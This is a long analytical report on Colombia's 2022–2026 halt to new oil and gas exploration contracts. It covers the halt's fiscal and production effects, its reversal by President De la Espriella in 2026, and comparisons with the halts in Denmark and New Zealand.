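The halt did not affect existing contracts. Colombia's Ministry of Mines and Energy counted 381 in force in its December 2022 stocktake, *Balance de contratos de hidrocarburos y recursos disponibles para la Transición Energética*. The hydrocarbons agency supervised 331 of them, Ecopetrol, the state-controlled oil company, managed 49 older ones, and the remaining one was a concession. Of the agency's contracts, 207 included areas still under exploration, not counting nine contracts for unconventional deposits.

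Not all of these were active. Companies had suspended work on 35 of the agency's contracts and were in the process of ending another 57, and the government hoped to revive some of them. Of the active contracts with exploration areas, 110 had exploration phases due to end between 2022 and 2032. The ministry lists 58 of them as ending in 2027 or later in its year-by-year count, but gives the number as 70 in its text. Companies can also ask for extensions. Many companies could therefore keep searching, drilling and developing what they found well after Petro left office.

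Petro's government was giving up fields that nobody had yet found while trying to pump more oil from the ones it had. In May 2024 Ocampo's successor, Ricardo Bonilla, announced a target of one million barrels a day, up from an average of 777,200 in 2023. Officials told the IMF the following year that they would rely on existing contracts and on enhanced recovery, which extracts more oil from fields already in use.

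Enerdata's figures for earlier rounds give an idea of how much Colombia gave up. It awarded 26 contracts in 2019, 4 areas in 2020 and 30 contracts in 2021, an average of 20 a year. At that pace, it would have awarded about 80 contracts in the four years it awarded none. The 2019 contracts came with an estimated $2.7 billion of investment, roughly $100 million each, so 80 contracts might have brought in some $8 billion over their lives. Companies might have wanted fewer or more contracts after 2022 than before.

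### How much Colombia depends on fossil fuels

Fossil fuels provide about 10% of Colombia's public revenue, 35% of its exports and 4% of its GDP, according to *Macro-Fiscal Impacts of Colombia's Energy Transition Plan*, by the IMF economists Arena, Garcia-Huitron and colleagues (2025). The export share varies considerably with oil and coal prices, and older estimates put it above 50%. The oil and coal industries employ only about 105,000 people directly, around 1% of the workforce, but producing regions rely on the royalties.

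Ecopetrol pumps about 60% of Colombia's oil. Colombia is also the world's fifth-largest exporter of thermal coal, the kind that power stations burn. Its coal output peaked at 91.5 million tonnes in 2017 and, after several mines closed, had dropped to 54.5 million by 2023, slightly below the estimate in the table of treaty members above. Natural gas matters mainly at home, where households cook with it and power stations burn more of it when drought reduces hydroelectric output.

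Giving up new fields is costly restraint for a country like Colombia. The cost is harder to estimate, because most of the figures opponents quoted describe the industry's general decline rather than the effect of the halt.

### The decline since 2022

The table shows the main measures. The 2021 reserves come from the ministry's stocktake and the 2025 reserves from the hydrocarbons agency. Moss (2026) summarises the agency's latest report in *Colombia’s Natural Gas Reserves Have Collapsed 54% Since 2018*, which attacks the halt. The earlier estimates of years of supply come from Gas Outlook's *Colombia braces for oil and gas phase-out decision*, and the oil output comes from S&P Global's *Pro-business presidential win could unlock Colombia's oil and gas sector* (2026). The import shares come from ANIF, a Colombian financial research body, as cited by jhoanbaron (2026) in *Colombia’s Gas Imports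 Soar From 3% to 23%*.

| Measure | Before the halt or near its start | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Oil output (barrels a day) | over 1 million (mid-2015) | 762,000 (April 2026) |
| Proven oil reserves (million barrels) | 2,039 (end of 2021) | 2,020 (end of 2025) |
| Years of oil at current output | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Proven gas reserves (billion cubic feet) | 3,164 (end of 2021) | 1,717 (end of 2025) |
| Years of gas at current output | 8 | 5.9 |
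| Imported share of gas consumption | 3% (2015–2023) | 23% (first quarter of 2026) |

"Years of supply" means proven reserves divided by one year's output, or how long the fuel would last if companies added no reserves. Colombia had between seven and eight years of oil when the halt began and still does, because companies kept adding reserves in old fields.

Gas has fared much worse. Output fell by 17% in 2025 alone, from 351 to 290 billion cubic feet. ANIF thought imports might reach 39% of consumption by the end of 2026. Imported gas, which arrives by ship as a chilled liquid, costs more than domestic gas. By March 2025 the main supplier in Bogotá had raised its rates by 36%, and the main supplier in Medellín by 21%.

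Campetrol, the chamber of oil service companies, estimated that the fall in output left 9.6 million barrels in the ground in 2025, which The Rio Times reported as a cost to the treasury of $660 million. That is about $69 a barrel, close to the full market price. The treasury collects only part of the price, through royalties, taxes and Ecopetrol's dividends, so its loss must have been well below $660 million. The hydrocarbons agency counts 29.6 trillion pesos of royalties between August 2022 and the end of 2025, and expects another 36 trillion, about 2% of one year's GDP, from the remaining proven reserves.

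The evidence on investment is mixed. PE Media Network's *Colombian O&G starts to feel investment squeeze* reports that exploration drilling in July 2024 was about 20% lower than a year earlier. Shell left its offshore gas projects in April 2025, but foreign direct investment in oil and gas rose by 21% that year, to $2.5 billion.

The cost of government borrowing rose. The IMF's *Colombia 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), the Fund's regular review of the economy, reports that Colombia sold $3.8 billion of bonds in April 2025 at interest rates of 7.5% and 8.75%. The margin over US government bonds was nearly one percentage point wider than at a similar sale six months earlier. A full point adds about $38 million a year in interest on that sale alone. Rating agencies downgraded the country again, and the central bank cut its interest rate more slowly than its neighbours did, partly because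 of the higher risk premium.

### What caused it

Colombia's oil output was falling long before Petro took office. It was above one million barrels a day in 2015. After years of decline, it rose in 2023, the first full year of the halt, to an average of 777,200. In the first eleven months of 2025 it averaged 746,400, according to Campetrol figures that Argus Media reported. Nearly nine-tenths of the fall between 2015 and 2025 had therefore happened by 2022.

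Oil output fell again in 2025, by 3.6%. Analysts cited by S&P Global attribute the long decline to lower investment, logistical problems and unrest in the producing regions. Government policy may explain some of the lower investment. Campetrol blamed a drop in rig activity on political uncertainty, volatile prices and civil unrest, BNamericas reported. But Colombia's mature basins lose an estimated 22% of their output each year unless companies drill new wells or otherwise offset the decline. Armed groups also attacked oil infrastructure 25 times in the first eight months of 2025, mostly in the eastern department of Arauca.

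In October 2022 Colombia's oil and gas companies argued that halting exploration could cut production by 47% in five years. A steady decline to that level would have reduced production by about 36% by April 2026, but it actually fell by a few per cent. Exploration never halted, because companies continued it under older contracts, so the forecast was a poor guide to the policy that Petro adopted.

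The gas figures are less damaging than the total suggests. Proven reserves fell by 347 billion cubic feet in 2025, and production accounts for 290 of that. Engineers' revised estimates for existing fields took off another 125, more than offsetting the 60 added by new discoveries and the 5 added by enhanced recovery. The agency sees four years of such revisions as a sign of how old the main gas fields are, and new contracts would not have put more gas in those fields. Reserves also fell by 347 billion cubic feet in 2022, when Petro governed for less than five months.

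Weather also affects imports. Moreau Santos and Godin, in *Moving away from fossil fuels*, link the 2023 surge in gas imports to drought, when gas-fired power stations had to make up for low reservoirs. Drought explains spikes better than it explains the rising share of imports in 2026, which is more likely due to shrinking domestic output.

The link between the halt and borrowing costs is weaker still. Colombia lost its investment-grade rating in July 2021, over a year before Petro's inauguration, after a tax reform failed amid mass protests. IMF staff compared Colombia with a "synthetic" Colombia, a weighted mix of Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Peru and South Africa built to match its earlier record, to see when investors began to treat the country differently. The risk premium on Colombia's foreign bonds followed the synthetic version until late 2020 and then rose above it. The gap narrowed markedly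 from 2023 to early 2024, when public finances improved and the halt was already in force. It widened again as the deficit grew from 4.2% of GDP in 2023 to 6.7% in 2024, and in June 2025 the government suspended its limit on deficits.

If the halt had been what worried lenders, the gap should have widened in 2023. The IMF does cite policy uncertainty alongside the deficit, and hostility to the oil industry may be part of that uncertainty, though probably a small part.

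### How the halt could still have done harm

Even so, there are some signs that Petro's government damaged the industry's prospects, which can happen well before any new contracts would have produced oil.

When companies decide whether to drill in a block they already hold, they consider whether they can later expand into neighboring areas and how the government will treat a discovery. Andrés Felipe Calderón Sánchez of the consultancy Welligence told S&P Global that Colombia has a stock of older contracts that companies have been reluctant to develop fully. Felipe Bayón, head of the oil company GeoPark and former head of Ecopetrol, has been open about investing elsewhere. According to S&P Global, Colombia's political climate helped persuade GeoPark to buy two blocks in Argentina's Vaca Muerta shale in 2025. Both men work in or for the industry, but they describe an effect that would take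 time to appear in output figures.

A company's market value can fall even sooner. Luis Miguel Morelli, a former head of the hydrocarbons agency, warned that Ecopetrol would lose value if it could not replace its reserves by exploring. The state owns most of Ecopetrol, so Colombians would bear much of that loss.

The halt also confined companies to blocks that were mostly exhausted, according to Rystad Energy's *Rich in heavy crude, short on time*. In 2025 they added just 4 million barrels of oil reserves through discoveries, against an average of 85 million a year from 2012 to 2018. Moss presents this as the result of Petro's policy. But his comparison skips 2019 to 2022, and the environmental group Censat argued in *Declinacion de nuevos descubrimientos de petroleo y gas en Colombia* (2023) that discoveries had been dwindling before the halt despite heavy spending on exploration. Without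 figures for the missing years, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came after August 2022. Enhanced recovery has covered the gap for now, adding 58 million barrels in the latest year, but it works only on oil that has already been discovered.

Colombia has already discovered about 10,500 billion cubic feet of gas that companies cannot yet count as reserves, six times its proven reserves. According to the agency's breakdown, environmental and social obstacles, such as licences and consultation with local communities, hold up 55% of this gas, and legal and contractual obstacles hold up another 29%. New exploration contracts would not remove these obstacles, though Moss suggests that the gas will stay out of reach as long as the government refuses to sign them.

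Taxes are the strongest rival explanation for any loss of investment. A 2022 reform introduced a windfall tax on oil profits, which the IMF economists put at 10% in 2023 and 15% in 2024, and stopped companies deducting royalties from taxable income until a court overturned that rule. Petro later used an emergency decree to reimpose an expired extraction tax, but the constitutional court suspended it in February 2026. The economists expect the halt and the taxes together to reduce oil output over the medium to long term. The new taxes and the Davos announcement both came in January 2023, so it is hard to tell which caused any drop in investment after that.

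### When a missing contract starts to matter

The terms of Colombia's contracts help separate early losses from later ones. A contract on land begins with a preliminary phase of up to two years, in which the company normally consults local communities, followed by up to six years of exploration. Offshore, exploration can last nine years, and evaluating a find can take another seven. Companies can move faster or ask for more time. Moss, who has no reason to exaggerate the delay, writes that exploration takes five to fifteen years to yield reserves. The table applies these periods to contracts that the agency might have signed near the start and the end of the halt.

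| Contract signed | Five years later | Exploration on land ends (8 years) | Exploration offshore ends (11 years) | Fifteen years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 2028 | 2031 | 2034 | 2038 |
| January 2026 | 2031 | 2034 | 2037 | 2041 |

Even on the quick schedule, a contract signed in January 2023 would have added no reserves until 2028. A company that found oil beside an existing pipeline might have started production sooner, so the halt has perhaps already reduced output by a few thousand barrels a day. But almost none of the oil that Colombia failed to pump in 2025, or the gas it imported in 2026, could have come from contracts that Petro refused to sign.

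The Uchuva gas field, off Colombia's Caribbean coast, shows how long it can take to get from a contract to production. Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, found gas there in 2022 under a contract that predates the halt. In December 2024 the partners estimated that the deposit could hold as much as 6 trillion cubic feet, enough to triple Colombia's reserves. Production is not expected before the end of the decade, about eight years after the discovery and longer after the contract.

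The other losses that could therefore have shown up by 2026 include seismic surveys that nobody commissioned, exploration jobs and investors' decisions in response to the news. Most of the $8 billion in investment would still have been to come, because even the earliest contract the halt prevented might not have left its preliminary phase until 2025.

How large might the later losses be? A rough estimate is possible. Colombia has more than 400 producing oil fields, which in 2023 pumped about 1,900 barrels a day each on average. The ministry gives undrilled prospects a 25% chance of success. If a quarter of the 80 missing contracts had each led to one average field, the result would have been

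80 × 0.25 × 1,900 = 38,000 barrels a day,

or about 5% of present output. At $69 a barrel that is worth a little under $1 billion a year before costs, roughly 0.2% of Colombia's GDP in 2024. The true figure could easily be several times larger. New fields usually produce more than old ones, the sum leaves out gas, and a single large discovery would swamp the average. Only eight fields in the country pumped more than 20,000 barrels a day in 2023. Companies explore in the hope of finding another of those, and a halt gives up the chance.

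In 2022 the ministry argued that existing contracts would be enough. It estimated that oil prospects in those contracts might add the equivalent of 33% of proven reserves, a figure that assumes every prospect succeeds. Using the ministry's own 25% chance of success, the expected addition is about 8%, or seven months of output. The case for doing without new contracts was always weaker for the 2030s than for Petro's own term.

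### The missing comparison

Measuring the halt's effect requires an estimate of how Colombia would have fared had it kept signing contracts under the same taxes, oil prices and security conditions. No study seems to have made that estimate yet for the period since 2022. The models that commentators cite mostly estimate other things.

The most alarming estimate, from Arena and colleagues at the IMF, is that after 30 years GDP would be 12% lower than if oil output stayed at its current level. Their scenario assumes that output falls by 95%, from depletion of every kind. Constant output is a useful benchmark for planning, but new contracts were not going to achieve it. Colombia was signing contracts in the seven years before the halt and still failed to keep output constant. Arena and colleagues also find that a broad package of economic reforms would more than make up the loss.

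Moreau Santos and Godin describe a model that French and Colombian institutions built together. It predicts that falling demand abroad for Colombia's fuel would weaken the peso and put pressure on foreign currency reserves.

Two more relevant Colombian studies, both from 2023, forecast what the halt would do. Rios, Velasco and Zambrano (2023), in *Efectos Macroeconómicos y Fiscales de una política de no exploración*, examined what would happen to public finances if exploration stopped and existing contracts continued. They concluded that oil revenue could fall substantially for the nation and the regions, and that lower exports and foreign investment would bring in fewer dollars. They expected the 2022 taxes to raise revenue at first and lower it later as production dropped. Benavides and Cabrales (2023), in *Costos de frenar la exploración de gas natural en dos escenarios*, estimated what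 scarcer gas would cost households, power stations and industry.

In *Exploring opposition to Colombia's pledge to suspend granting new oil and gas*, Edwards (2026) examined 20 articles about the halt in five national newspapers and magazines. He found none in which opponents supported their claims with technical information. Former president Iván Duque, for example, called the halt "economic and social suicide". Edwards sympathises with the policy and treats much of this criticism as a way of delaying climate action. He has a point about the quality of the opponents' arguments, but better evidence for some of their fears was available in Bogotá, and the newspapers could have used it.

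In September 2025, the IMF projected that Colombia's oil output would rise to about 824,000 barrels a day by 2027 and stay there until 2030, even though its baseline assumes no new exploration contracts. The projection looks too high, because output in 2025 has already fallen well short of the IMF's forecast. Still, IMF staff evidently did not think that an absence of new contracts would by itself lower output before 2030.

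### What the sacrifice was for

Petro gave his fullest defence at COP28, where he announced that Colombia would join the treaty bloc. In the speech, which Fossil Fuel Treaty published, he admitted it was a paradox for a country that lives from oil and coal to sit beside nations that might disappear and ask for zero new exploration worldwide. He said his own society would call it economic suicide, but that the real danger was "omnicide", the extinction of life on the planet. The environment ministry's account of the event, *Colombia leads Latin America in the call for the non-proliferation* (MinAmbiente, 2023), adds that Colombia hoped to inspire other governments to seek a mandate for treaty negotiations.

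His government also had a more self-interested argument. Vélez said at Davos that the oil and gas economy would lose value as other countries decarbonised. Colombia is a high-cost producer, and the World Bank expects demand for its oil to drop sharply from 2030. On this view, new fields might start producing just as the market shrank. The broker WTW and the Universidad de los Andes estimated that moving too slowly would cost more than $88 billion in lost output by 2050.

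Few Colombian politicians outside Petro's camp seem to have thought that stopping exploration was good business, and his own finance minister hesitated. A government without Petro's convictions would probably have kept signing exploration contracts, so the halt was a stronger signal of his commitment than it would have been if stopping were good business.

Petro also claimed that tourism and clean energy could fill the gap in the short term, which Edwards, though generally favourable, calls overly optimistic. Under the more cautious national development plan, income from oil and coal exports would help pay for the transition. The rest would have to come from private investors and from abroad. At the same COP28 event, Timor-Leste's president, José Ramos-Horta, said that producers like his country needed "predictable, considerable financial support" from richer nations.

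Colombia has received little of that compared with what it needs. The World Bank estimates that its energy transition requires about $92 billion in additional investment by 2050, and IMF staff think private money would have to cover at least 80%. In October 2024 the government presented a portfolio of projects in clean energy, nature tourism, farming and conservation for which it hoped to attract $40 billion, none of which had been promised. Edwards mentions new investments by the Italian energy company Enel and others, but the IMF economists, writing almost a year after the launch, still described Colombia's climate finance as below potential.

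Between 2020 and 2024, Colombian borrowers, mostly the government, issued $15.3 billion in bonds with social or environmental labels. Only about $4.7 billion of that, or 30%, was in green bonds. Some of this borrowing predates the halt, and all of it has to be repaid, unlike a grant from a richer country.

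## How Colombia's halt was reversed in 2026

Petro could not stand again in 2026 because Colombia's constitution limits presidents to one term. Abelardo de la Espriella, a right-wing lawyer, came first in the presidential election on 31 May but fell short of a majority. On 21 June he won the runoff against Iván Cepeda, a left-wing senator and ally of Petro, by about 250,000 votes. He had promised to resume signing exploration contracts and, according to Carbon Brief's *What change of power in Colombia could mean for world's fossil-fuel transition*, to pursue "fracking to the max". He has not yet made all the changes he has announced.

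### Announcements and legal changes

De la Espriella took office on 7 August. Within a week his government had chosen Ernesto Forero to run the National Hydrocarbons Agency, according to *Ernesto Forero será el nuevo director de la Agencia Nacional de Hidrocarburos* (Trujillo Velásquez, 2026). *Gobierno de la Espriella levanta prohibición y reabre venta de carbón colombiano* (Marín, 2026) reported that later that month the president signed a decree ending Petro's ban on coal exports to Israel. Petro had imposed that ban by decree, so lifting it took another, whereas the exploration halt had no text to repeal.

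On 25 September De la Espriella announced that his government was "fully" reopening exploration and the signing of new contracts, including for fracking. He was speaking at the swearing-in of Ecopetrol's new president, Joaquín Gutiérrez, in Santa Marta, where Petro's government had hosted its fossil fuel conference five months earlier. Gutiérrez had managed De la Espriella's election campaign and had never worked in the oil industry.

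*De la Espriella anunció una nueva era para el sector minero-energético* (2026), in the Cali newspaper El País, treated the speech as lifting the restrictions on oil and gas contracts. *De la Espriella announces the reopening of oil exploration in Colombia* (2026), in MercoPress, noted that the speech did not itself change the legal framework. Both descriptions are fair. Petro's policy was to refuse to sign new contracts, so a president who says he will sign them has ended it. But a company still cannot explore a new area until the agency signs a contract with it.

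| Date in 2026 | Step | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | The president announces a full reopening | None in law |
| 2 October | The hydrocarbons agency reserves 19.9 million hectares for study | The agency can prepare to offer the land, but awards no contracts |
| By 27 October | The government revokes the order protecting the Amazon | One legal barrier to new mining and oil contracts there disappears |
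| By 7 November | The environmental agency drops three permit conditions for an offshore gas well, Komodo-X1 | Ecopetrol has fewer conditions to meet, but has set no drilling date |

The land reservation is the nearest thing to a new bidding round. It covers 12 sedimentary basins, according to GDA's *Para reabrir búsqueda de crudo y gas reservan 19 millones de hectáreas* (2026). About 9.8 million of the 19.9 million hectares are offshore, where exploration takes longest. The agency must now decide how to select companies and what terms to offer them.

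The Amazon order had kept new mining and oil contracts out of 42% of the country, a protection Petro's government announced at COP30 in November 2025. Martínez (2026), in *Colombia Revokes Amazon Mining and Oil Ban*, reported that the new government justified the revocation on the grounds that its predecessor had skipped a consultation. The Amazon's main oil basin, Caguán-Putumayo, is not among the 12 that the agency reserved while the order stood. The revocation has therefore made contracts there possible without putting any land on offer.

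The Komodo-X1 decision, described in *Colombia Eases Rules for Ecopetrol Gas Well* (Martínez, 2026), helps a project that Ecopetrol already had. Most of what the hydrocarbons agency plans to do next would also help existing projects. In early November Forero presented a strategy for reactivating contracts and speeding up projects. He hoped to revive projects in the first quarter of 2027, at a cost of about $10 billion, according to *Se estima que la reactivación petrolera demandará alrededor de US$10.000 millones* (Becerra Silva, 2026). No new exploration contract or bidding round appears to have followed by early December. This roughly matches what Calderón of Welligence predicted before the runoff, when he told S&P Global that drilling under existing contracts could pick up almost at once but that new rounds would take time.

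Other parts of the programme are harder to carry out. Dorian Kantor, a political scientist and consultant interviewed in S&P Global's *De la Espriella's victory in Colombia could accelerate energy projects* (2026), grouped the president's plans by the power they require. The president can restart conventional contracting on his own, and he can also change Ecopetrol's strategy because the state owns about 88% of the company. He needs Congress to pass the tax and royalty incentives that would make exploration attractive, and analysts expected him to need a coalition of several parties there. Kantor thought the constitution and the courts would prevent the president from allowing fracking.

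That last judgement may be too strong. Colombia's highest administrative court upheld the country's fracking rules in July 2022. But the government would still have to reverse the cancellation of the two pilot projects and deal with regulatory and judicial restrictions. MercoPress noted that the government has not explained the status of those restrictions.

### Which coalition Colombia left

Colombia left the group that grew out of the April conference in Santa Marta. Ireland's Department of Climate, Energy and the Environment confirmed the withdrawal in a statement that AsiaOne carried on 15 November. Colombia's environment ministry and presidential office did not answer questions about it. By contrast, the new government's foreign ministry issued a communiqué when Colombia left the Hague Group, a bloc of states that coordinates legal and diplomatic measures against Israel, as Semana's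 *Gobierno de Abelardo De La Espriella anuncia que Colombia se retira* (2026) reported in October.

Neither the treaty campaign nor the Colombian government appears to have announced that Colombia has left the treaty bloc. Colombia may still be a member, despite reversing the exploration halt that made its endorsement notable, because nobody has ended its membership. Membership carries no obligations, so a president who wants more drilling can leave his predecessor's endorsement in place without inconvenience.

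The other countries in the Santa Marta group carried on. Ireland and Tuvalu were already due to take over leadership from Colombia and the Netherlands, and the Irish department said the process was "bigger than any one country". Irene Vélez, who had announced the halt at Davos as mines minister and later became environment minister, said Santa Marta had "a life of its own". On 17 November, a coalition of countries was still asking for the COP31 agreement to include concrete commitments to abandon fossil fuels, according to Crónica del Quindío's *Países exigen compromisos para abandonar combustibles fósiles* (2026).

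No government appears to have tried to penalise Colombia for leaving, or to have offered it anything to stay. Its new environment minister, Fabio Arjona, defended the reversal on environmental grounds, arguing that Petro's restrictions on gas had contributed to shortages and pushed some industries towards dirtier fuels. Gas does emit less carbon dioxide than coal or oil when it burns, so his argument partly supports gas projects that companies could finish soon. It does little to justify new oil contracts, and gas from new exploration contracts would arrive too late to relieve the present shortage.

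### Why the halt was easy to undo

In November 2022 the acting head of the hydrocarbons agency under Petro told Reuters that the policy was not "written in stone" and that the agency could open a bidding round whenever the government decided to, according to Energy Magazine's *Colombia aún no ha tomado decisión sobre nueva exploración de petróleo* (2022). Vélez's announcement two months later clarified the policy but did not make it any more binding.

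A stricter option was the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, which Denmark and Costa Rica launched in 2021 for governments committed to ending production. To join, Colombia would have had to put its halt into law and set an end date for all production, as Climate Home News' *Colombia's new president Gustavo Petro pledges to keep fossil fuels* explained at the time of Petro's election. His government did neither and instead joined the treaty bloc, which didn't require a law or an end date.

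The government did seek a law to ban fracking. Earlier bills had stalled in Congress, and in July 2026 the government said it would file another when the new Congress convened on the 20th, according to El País' *Gobierno radicará proyecto de ley para prohibir el fracking en Colombia* (2026). Petro would have 18 days left in office on that date. A Colombian bill normally needs four debates, with at least eight days between the two in each chamber and fifteen days between the chambers. That adds up to at least 31 days, so the bill had almost no chance of becoming law before he left. It also didn't cover ordinary exploration contracts.

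Petro had reason not to ask Congress for a general ban, because he lacked a dependable majority and a defeat would have given his opponents a vote to cite against the halt. A ban written into law could still have been repealed, as New Zealand's was. But De la Espriella would have needed a majority in Congress to repeal it, and he might have had to make concessions to get one.

The few people with a direct interest in keeping the halt had little power to defend it. Its costs fell on Ecopetrol, the treasury and the producing regions, all of which had political influence. Much of its benefit, a slightly smaller oil supply from the 2030s on, would have gone to foreigners and future Colombians. Even the argument that the halt would help Colombia's economy depended on forecasts of falling demand. No company made money from the absence of new contracts, so none had a commercial reason to lobby for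 the halt.

Indigenous communities on land that companies might have explored did stand to gain from the halt, but they already had a better protection. An International Labour Organization convention requires the state to consult them before a project goes ahead, and Kantor notes that Colombia treats this as a fundamental right. A president cannot remove it by changing policy. Jose Manuel Restrepo, De la Espriella's running mate, said during the campaign that consultations needed a redesign, but any rewrite of the framework would have to go through Congress.

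A halt on new contracts is also easier to reverse than the contracts themselves. Petro honoured the 381 contracts he inherited because cancelling them would have broken the law and exposed the state to claims. De la Espriella had no equivalent obligation to continue the halt, which lasts only if each new government renews it. Any contracts his government signs before August 2030 will bind the next president and can end the halt for decades.

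Global Government Forum's *Breaking free from fossil fuels is urgent but hard* blames political opposition, institutional inertia and the continuing importance of fossil fuel revenue for weakening many of Petro's reforms. Those obstacles explain why it was difficult to make the halt firmer. They matter less in explaining why it ended, because ending it required only a president who disagreed with it.

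### Did energy decide the election?

Energy policy may have tipped the election without mattering much to most voters, but so could many other issues. Cepeda would have won if 125,000 people had switched to him from De la Espriella. That is about one in 180 of all voters, if turnout was similar to the 2022 runoff, when about 22.7 million people voted.

Dialogue Earth's *Colombia elections a litmus test for fossil fuel phaseout* cites a 2025 survey of almost 2,500 adults in 141 Colombian cities and municipalities. In it, 78% agreed that the state needed oil and gas to pay for social programmes and public investment, and 80% considered oil positive for Colombia. But someone could agree with both statements and still support the halt, which allowed existing production to continue.

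Andrés Gómez, who leads the treaty campaign's advocacy in Latin America, told Dialogue Earth that the transition was probably the most attacked policy of Petro's government from the beginning. He was well placed to know, but politicians and newspapers may attack a policy that sways few voters. Rising household gas bills gave the opposition a complaint that voters could check themselves. Petro's visible hostility to the industry probably mattered more in the campaign than whether the halt had caused the increases.

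Voters had at least as much reason to care about security. In June 2025 a gunman shot Miguel Uribe Turbay, a senator seeking the presidency, at a rally in Bogotá, and he died two months later. Armed groups had expanded while Petro tried to negotiate with them, and De la Espriella promised to crush them. Susana Muhamad, an environment minister under Petro, gave a third explanation in Equator's *In Evil Hour*, crediting the right's ability to mobilise conservative Colombians abroad, especially in places like Miami and Houston. As a member of the defeated side, she had some reason to prefer an explanation that did not involve her government's record.

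The election result is poor evidence that Colombians rejected the halt itself. Petro had made the same promise about exploration in 2022 and won by about 700,000 votes. After four years of the policy, Cepeda, who was close to Petro, still got nearly half the vote. Energy most likely helped De la Espriella a little, while crime and general discontent with the government helped him more.

### Whether other producers followed

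Petro wanted Colombia's example to persuade other producers, but between 2022 and 2026 no country that extracts more fossil fuel than Colombia appears to have stopped licensing because of it.

During Colombia's halt, other countries in the Americas expanded oil exploration or production. Brazil sold 34 exploration blocks in June 2025, 19 of them near the mouth of the Amazon. Guyana's output has grown quickly, and Argentina has expanded production from its Vaca Muerta shale. An executive of the Argentine oil company YPF said in June 2026 that Uruguay had licensed all its deepwater acreage and that this year's surge in oil prices was leading companies to take more risks in exploration, according to S&P Global. In the United States, Congress required the government in 2025 to hold at least 30 more offshore lease sales in the Gulf of Mexico.

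Britain comes closest to being an exception. Measured by energy, it produces somewhat more oil and gas than Colombia, but less fossil fuel in total when coal is included. In November 2025 its government confirmed that it would issue no new licences to explore for oil and gas, though it would allow some drilling near existing fields. But Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, had already ruled out new North Sea fields in January 2023, at the same Davos meeting where Vélez announced Colombia's halt. British campaigners had been demanding such a policy for years. Colombia may have encouraged them, but there is no sign that it changed the government's decision.

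Colombia had more success at bringing governments together. Because it produces oil, it was probably a more persuasive host for the Santa Marta conference than a country with none would have been. Natalie Jones of the International Institute for Sustainable Development said that 23 countries had announced national or regional road maps away from fossil fuels, or plans to write them, according to an Associated Press report that AsiaOne republished. Vélez cited Finland, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands as signs of momentum, along with Britain and Brazil, which were working on their road maps. Of those six, only Brazil extracts more than Colombia, and it has kept auctioning blocks.

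### Two readings of the reversal

On one view, the reversal shows that the halt was a real sacrifice. Politicians gain little by campaigning against a promise that takes nothing away from voters. Tuvalu, for example, has never had an oil industry, so a candidate there is unlikely to win an election by opposing limits on oil production. De la Espriella could make the halt an issue because many Colombians believed they were losing something by it.

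But the new government has also abandoned positions that cost Colombia very little. De la Espriella left the Santa Marta group, for example, even though it put no binding obligations on its members. His government seems to be discarding Petro's foreign policy as a whole, so its reversal of the halt is weak evidence of how much the halt cost. The contracts that Colombia did not sign are better evidence of that. Petro's refusal to sign them for four years, while public finances worsened, is also better evidence of his sincerity than anything his successor did.

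Petro was sincere, but other governments needed to know what Colombia would do after him. Patell and Guest call this problem type shift. A foreign official who concluded in 2023 that Colombia was serious would have been right about its president but wrong to expect the halt to last into the 2030s, when it would have begun to reduce output noticeably. If each election had an even chance of producing a president who wanted new contracts, the halt would have had one chance in eight of surviving the elections of 2026, 2030 and 2034.

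The rival view is that costly restraint does not last when a country acts alone. Colombia had allies in the treaty bloc, but most had no production to hold back and little money to offer. Larger producers might not have saved the halt by joining it, either. If Brazil and Guyana had also stopped licensing, oil prices would eventually have risen and made Colombia's unexplored land more tempting to drill.

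Partners could have helped by making the halt expensive to end, for example by paying for imported gas or clean power only while it lasted. Instead, what foreign pressure there was favoured drilling. Donald Trump supported De la Espriella, and after the runoff the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said he looked forward to stronger economic ties.

The second view explains more, though the lack of partners was only part of the problem. A law, a fund that paid only while the halt held, or a domestic industry that profited from it would each have given the next president something to lose by ending the halt. The election was also so close that if one voter in 180 had chosen differently, Cepeda would be president. The halt would then probably still be in force, and its supporters could cite Colombia as a producer that had kept its restraint under a new president.

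## Denmark and New Zealand: two other producers that stopped licensing

Denmark and New Zealand are much richer than Colombia and relied far less on oil and gas when they stopped offering new areas for exploration. Their halts also had firmer political backing than Petro's. New Zealand's parliament wrote its ban into law, and Denmark's government won the agreement of parties on both the left and the right. The Danish halt is still in force after six years, but New Zealand's parliament repealed its ban in 2025, after nearly seven years.

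### The Danish agreement of 2020

In December 2020 Denmark's Social Democratic government and five other parties agreed to cancel the country's eighth licensing round and all future rounds, and to end oil and gas extraction in the North Sea by 2050. Together the six parties held more than four-fifths of the seats in parliament.

Denmark was the largest oil producer in the European Union, which includes neither Norway nor Britain, but its output was small by world standards. Offshore Engineer's *Denmark to End Oil and Gas Exploration and Production by 2050* put its 2020 output at 83,000 barrels of oil a day, plus gas equivalent to another 21,000. Production had peaked in 2004 and since dropped to less than a fifth of that level, according to the Danish Ministry of Energy, Utilities and Climate's *Oil and natural gas exploitation in the North Sea*.

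Denmark gave up little revenue. In *Fremtiden for olie- og gasindvinding i Nordsøen* (2020), the Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities expected the deal to reduce future output by 9 to 15%, or about 151 million barrels of oil equivalent, and to cost the state DKK 13.25 billion (about $2.1 billion) by 2050. That was about 15% of the DKK 87.6 billion the state had been expected to collect from the North Sea. Over 30 years, the loss averages about DKK 440 million a year, less than 0.04% of Danish public revenue.

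Few companies wanted the acreage anyway. The eighth licensing round had attracted "lacklustre interest" since its launch in 2018, according to Argus Media's *Denmark to phase out oil and gas production by 2050* (2020). Total, the largest operator in Danish waters, withdrew from the round two months before the deal, leaving one applicant.

In return, the companies already producing could keep their licences, most of which run to 2042, and the parties promised them stable rules until 2050. The government could still grant some new licences, either for blocks next to existing fields or through "mini-rounds" for particular areas, as long as extraction ended by 2050. Upstream's *Total welcomes 'clarity' of landmark Danish decision to end fossil fuel era* (2020) reported that Total welcomed the "clarity" of the decision. That reaction suggests the company lost little of value.

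The direct benefit to the climate was doubtful. The Danish Council on Climate Change, an independent advisory body, estimated that for every 100 tonnes of emissions avoided by cutting Danish production, extra production abroad would add between 65 and 95. The consultancy Copenhagen Economics thought global emissions would rise, because the oil that replaced Denmark's would be dirtier to extract. The Danish Energy Agency judged any effect too small to support a firm conclusion.

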